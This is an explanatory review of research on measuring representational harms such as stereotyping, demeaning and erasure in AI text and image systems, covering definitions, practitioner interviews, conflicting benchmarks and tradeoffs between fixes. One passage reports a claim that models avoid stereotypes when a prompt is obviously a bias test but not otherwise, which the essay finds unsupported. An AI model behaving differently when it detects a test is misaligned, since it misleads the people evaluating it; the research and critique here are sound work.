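Corvi and colleagues say that entrenchment happens as the system generates its output. The text must first activate a hierarchy by bringing it to the reader's attention. Asking where the local gay community likes to meet activates a hierarchy but is harmless. To entrench the hierarchy, the text must also assert that it is right, justify it, encourage people to act on it, or serve as an attempt to change its make-up or consequences. For example, "Gay people don't belong here" entrenches a hierarchy by encouraging exclusion.

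An annotator can find all of these in the text, but they don't show that the hierarchy has become stronger, just as a request for salt doesn't show that anyone passed it. Corvi and colleagues make a similar point about another perlocutionary effect, people's reduced ability to take part in public debate. They say researchers can't measure it from outputs alone and should probably study how people behave over time under different experimental conditions. The same seems to apply to entrenchment.

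They could answer that entrenchment is different because reproducing a harmful picture of the world is itself a way of entrenching it, but then the harm follows from the act by definition, and saying that a text entrenches a hierarchy adds little to saying that it demeans a group. This answer also places the harm at the moment a system generates the text, which fits poorly with a theory that locates meaning in uptake, because nobody may read the text. Counts of stereotyping, demeaning and erasing acts are still useful, since a developer may want to prevent such text whatever its measured effects. But they measure only what a system produced, and evidence of stronger hierarchies would have to come from studies of people.

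### Erasure by omission

Erasure is especially hard to annotate because it is often an omission. The erasing patterns include failing to recognise a group, but the example given is an explicit denial that the group exists. An annotator looking for such statements would find nothing wrong with a caption that didn't mention that the marchers were women.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, offer a way to deal with omissions. They are affiliated with universities and Mila, a Quebec research institute, but the work began in a collaboration between Microsoft Research and Mila. Two of them, Su Lin Blodgett and Alexandra Olteanu, also worked on FairPrism. They argue that any definition of erasure must specify six things, which they illustrate with a news summary stating that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting".

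The target is what the text may erase, here the role of the police. The object of analysis is the summary. The background conditions are patterns that a system should not repeat, such as news reports that play down police violence. The base knowledge is what the summary should reflect, here the original article. If the article doesn't say who fired, leaving that out is not a fault in the summary. The alternative is a better version, such as "police officers shot and killed him". The last component, de-emphasis, is how the original wording makes the target less prominent than the alternative does.

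Of the nine earlier papers on erasure that Liu and colleagues reviewed, few stated what a better output would have been. Writing out the better output lets an annotator see what is missing from the text. It also shows the researcher's own judgement about what the text should have said, so others can dispute it. Liu and colleagues describe the definition from Corvi and colleagues as already specialised for social groups, whereas the definition Liu and colleagues use also covers topics, histories and languages.

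### Use by researchers outside Microsoft

Corvi and colleagues wrote about text but suggested that others could adapt their approach to images. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) have since used the approach's three broad categories, but not its 36 patterns, to sort failures of text-to-image systems in *Going PLACES*. The project, led from Google DeepMind, collected about 26,000 pairs of prompts and images that participants in Ghana, Nigeria and India had marked as harmful. The sorting relied on written comments, which accompanied only about 15% of the pairs, and left out Nigeria because it had too few comments. Participants were trying to make the systems fail, so the collection doesn't measure how common any failure is.

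One prompt for a surgeon from the Ewe, a West African ethnic group, produced an image of a white man operating on a sheep. Rastogi and colleagues count this as erasure, along with an image of the Hindu goddess Saraswati holding a guitar instead of a veena. They classify scenes of poverty generated from prompts about everyday life as demeaning. They include prompts for a religious Indian that produced only Hindus under stereotyping, but they also say that these images erase other religions. This problem appears only across many images, and Corvi and colleagues left such cases for later work.

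Engelmann and Susser, of Cornell University, use "erasure" more narrowly in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026). They distinguish two forms of omission: failing to represent a group at all, and representing it with symbols that belong to another, usually dominant, group. They call only the second erasure. Saraswati's guitar would fit that definition, but a tagger with no word for *menorah*, which Katzman and colleagues call erasing, would seem to belong to the first form. Two studies could therefore agree on what the systems did but report different amounts of erasure in the same outputs.

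Engelmann and Susser also argue that more accurate portrayals won't necessarily solve the problem. They note that image searches for "doctor" that returned mostly men roughly matched the American workforce at the time but could still reinforce women's lower status. Members of a group may also disagree about what an accurate picture of them would be. Engelmann and Susser would instead ask whether an output undermines people's ability to take part in society as equals, a standard they take from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. This standard fits the Microsoft papers' focus on hierarchy but is harder to turn into annotation guidelines. Engelmann and Susser say that people have to settle what equal standing requires through public debate, and that the question can't be left to designers or technical procedures alone.

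## Using the measurements: obstacles in companies and conflicts between fixes

Researchers publish datasets such as FairPrism so that others can test their systems. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose jobs involved evaluating systems built on large language models, to find out whether companies use these datasets. Harvey did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, and Wallach and Blodgett were among the co-authors.

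The hour-long interviews took place between June and August 2024. Six participants worked for large technology companies, three for AI start-ups, two for large companies in other industries and one for a non-profit. The researchers started from seven properties that a measurement instrument should have, and coded the transcripts for problems with each.

| Property | What it requires | Role in participants' decisions |
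|---|---|---|
| Validity | The instrument measures what people think it measures | A primary concern |
| Specificity | It suits the particular system, use and setting | A primary concern |
| Interpretability | People can understand the scores | Usually came after the first two |
| Actionability | People can act on the scores | Usually came after the first two |
| Reliability | Similar uses give similar results | Rarely affected the choice |
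| Scalability | It can handle a growing workload | Mattered mainly for checks on live systems |
| Extensibility | People can adapt it to other systems and settings | Nobody reported considering it |

Recruitment was difficult, partly because many people had signed confidentiality agreements. Harvey and colleagues sent cold emails to 73 practitioners and interviewed only one of them. The other participants came through professional contacts, social media and referrals. People who had struggled with public instruments may also have been more willing to talk. The study can therefore show which obstacles exist, but not how common they are.

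The study is also weak evidence that the list of properties is complete. Participants named no others, but interviewers were supposed to ask about any of the seven that a participant hadn't mentioned, according to the interview guide in the study's earlier workshop version, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024).

### Why companies build their own tests

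No more than one or two of the 12 participants used any given public instrument. Some participants doubted that the instruments were valid. One had examined a dataset that was supposed to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many of its examples merely contained gender-related words. Another said that every public benchmark their team used had a few entries that made no sense, which made the team question the rest.

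All 12 participants had rejected instruments that didn't fit their systems. A test built from casual conversations may reveal little about an assistant for office workers, and a general list of racial stereotypes may include few that a particular product would produce. Many had built their own tests from company data instead.

Half of the participants were uneasy about using public benchmarks at all. A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions, and developers rarely disclose that data. According to the workshop version, some participants used public benchmarks only as inspiration for private ones.

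A score could also be hard to use. One participant asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Others gave low priority to measuring harms they had no plan to reduce.

Few participants considered reliability when choosing an instrument. Harvey and colleagues suggest this is because most instruments had already failed on validity or specificity. That is plausible, but companies that build their own instruments still need reliable ones. If a score changes from one run to the next, a company can't tell whether a fix has worked.

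Practical obstacles could keep participants from using even a suitable instrument. Some couldn't send customers' data to an outside tool, and one had to recreate a dataset because of its licence. Others had no time to search for instruments that probably existed. "So usually we end up making our own thing," one said. Another worked at a company that preferred a short list of cases that a system must pass before release, as in ordinary software testing. This participant didn't know how to pick 30 such cases from a large benchmark.

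Weak incentives made these problems worse. According to the workshop version, some participants' colleagues thought measuring openly demeaning text was a waste of effort because safety-trained models were so unlikely to produce it. But representational harms can be subtler, such as an omission or a pattern across many outputs, and only measurement could show whether openly demeaning text is as rare as they thought.

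### Making instruments easier to adapt

Harvey and colleagues ask designers to publish their systematized concept, or explicit definition, separately from the instrument. Otherwise, a company can't tell whether an instrument that misses flattering stereotypes is faulty or was never meant to detect them.

They also want designers to explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with one of 0.8, and to publish the range of scores the instrument gives on familiar datasets. A company could then see whether its result was unusual, though it would still have to decide how much harm to accept.

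Their main proposal is to make instruments modular, so that a company can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. A bank testing a customer-service chatbot might keep a published definition of demeaning language but use its own customers' questions. It could run the test on its own computers, which would ease the security problem. It could also avoid data whose licence forbids commercial use. Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy for text already allows some of this, because users choose which groups and patterns to look for.

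The more closely an instrument fits one system, the harder it usually is to adapt to another. Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers supply an adaptable instrument and that companies tailor it. Annotation guidelines that work for short chatbot replies may fail on long reports, so companies have to check the instrument's validity again in each new setting. Harvey and colleagues ask designers to release code and guidance for these checks, and to make it easy to compare results from the original and adapted versions. Without that comparison, two companies could report scores from adapted versions of the same test that measure very different things.

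These recommendations come partly from research on measurement in health care, and the study didn't test whether they would lead more companies to use public instruments. The recommendations address fit, security and licensing better than time and incentives. Checking an adapted instrument takes work, and a company that sees little reason to measure representational harms may skip the check.

### Whether one benchmark is enough

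*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against relying on a single well-known benchmark, as a company short of time might prefer to do. The researchers, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering nine types of bias, including caste, accent, gender and race. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and two versions of Grok 4.1. The seven tasks included choosing which of two people should get a position, filling in a blank and continuing a story. The stereotype score was the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when asked which of two sentences was more plausible and 0.99 when filling in blanks.

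Those two numbers aren't on the same scale. Kumar and colleagues treat 0.5 as neutral throughout, but one task has three options, only one of them stereotypical, so random answers would score about 0.33. In another, the model has to assign jobs "based on common societal perceptions", which is close to an instruction to stereotype. Comparing two models on the same task avoids most of this problem, but the results still conflict between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 stereotyped much less than GPT-5.4-mini on the plausibility questions (0.16 against 0.70) but much more when completing sentences (0.87 against 0.57). A company choosing between them could get opposite answers from two reasonable tests.

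Kumar and colleagues also claim that models avoid stereotypes when a prompt is obviously a test of bias but reproduce them when it isn't. Their averages don't support this as a general rule, since four of the seven models stereotyped more on the obvious tests.

### When one fix causes another harm

Even a sound measurement doesn't determine what to do about the harm. When Google stopped its Photos app from labelling anything as a gorilla, users lost little beyond the ability to search for apes. Katzman and colleagues describe cases where removing a tag does more damage.

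The obvious way to stop an image tagger from reifying gender or race is to remove every tag that names a gender or racial group. This also makes members of those groups less visible to anyone who might use the tags to target them. But the obvious way to stop a tagger from erasing groups is to add such tags and apply them correctly. Naming a group can bring recognition of an injustice, as with the women marching for the vote, or draw attention to privilege when people usually leave the group unnamed, as they do with men. The same conflict affects tags for objects and customs. Deleting the names of religious garments would prevent a tagger from misapplying them in a demeaning way, but it would also erase the religion's traditions.

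Stereotyping presents a similar problem. If a tagger describes Black and white football players differently, its developers could make it use each tag at the same rate for both groups. That would remove a stereotype about athletes, but it could also hide real differences in the players' experiences. For instance, a photograph of Black players protesting against racism may need tags that few pictures of white players need.

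Experiments with language models suggest that this risk is real. Angelina Wang, who co-led the image-tagging paper, later worked on *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), which examined 37 fairness benchmarks for language models. In 32 of them, a model could do well by treating all groups identically. The researchers then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which called for distinguishing between groups. Some concerned facts, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation, and others values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

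The researchers tested three of the larger models available in late 2024 with four prompts that told them to be unbiased. The prompts nearly always made the models worse at recognising differences that mattered. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say, when given such a prompt, that neither sex was. The factual questions provide stronger evidence than the other questions, where a reader who rejects the researchers' views on affirmative action or cultural appropriation could dispute some of the "correct" answers.

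Telling models to pay more attention to differences had the opposite drawback, making them distinguish between groups even when they shouldn't have. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tried a two-step method on ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. The model first decided whether group differences mattered to a question, then answered it. On the questions about values alone, this method gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

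That score counts only questions where a difference matters, so it doesn't penalise a model for saying that a difference matters when it doesn't. GPT-5.6-Luna said that differences mattered in 97% of the affirmative-action questions, but they mattered in only half. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may move the shortcut to the first step instead of removing it.

### Filters and the people who use them

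Filters can also erase groups by mistake. A company may reasonably want to remove pornographic images that demean women, but it usually needs software to find them, and the software makes errors. Katzman and colleagues note that when the blogging platform Tumblr banned adult content in 2018, it also removed posts from queer and sex-positive communities.

New York City's Commission on Human Rights investigated and claimed that Tumblr's porn ban had disproportionately affected LGBTQ+ users, according to Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement*. Tumblr agreed to have an expert check its moderation algorithms for bias and to review about 3,000 cases in which users had successfully appealed a removal. Those cases are useful because they are known mistakes, but they leave out everyone who lost a post and never appealed.

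Katzman and colleagues argue that the right balance depends partly on how people will use a system. The developers of a tagger for a social media platform might remove risky tags, accepting some erasure to avoid stereotyping or demeaning people in front of a large audience. The developers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might keep those tags, because a missing tag leaves out something a sighted person could see. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't settle the second case, because a blind user can't check a tag against the picture, so a wrong tag may also do more damage.

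### Where to intervene

Locating the source of a harm narrows the choice of fixes. In their captioning study, Wang and colleagues suggest fixes for each stage where a harm can arise. If the human-written captions already contain the harm, developers could collect new ones and retrain the system. This would be a sensible first step against captions that call women *girls*, since the human captions for COCO did so too. If the harm first appears in the system's captions, developers could change the language model or edit its output. If it appears in the vision model's labels, they could train that model to rely less on misleading associations or to recognise rare objects better.

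Editing the output is often difficult. Software can delete an insulting adjective and leave a grammatical sentence, but deleting a noun usually means rewriting the sentence. Lists of banned words can also erase the people those words describe. *Twink*, a slang term for a young gay man, can be an insult or an ordinary description depending on who uses it, and a ban removes both uses.

Wang and colleagues also mention making a system less likely to name animals when people are in the picture. This would reduce the risk of another *gorilla* label, but some captions would leave out a person's dog. They didn't try any of these fixes, so it's unknown how well each would work.

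"Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning" warns against designing a fix around one measure of a harm without checking it against other measures. For example, training VinVL to write more varied captions could reduce erasing but increase demeaning.

Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that the warning also applies to current models. When asked to match a caste to an unflattering description such as "polluted", the models refused 8.7% of the time on average, compared with 1.0% when the description was flattering, such as "pure". When they answered, they nearly always chose the stereotypical caste. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference in refusals to safety training, although they didn't compare the models before and after it. A test that used only unflattering descriptions wouldn't show how readily the models associate purity with Brahmins, the caste traditionally ranked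 highest.
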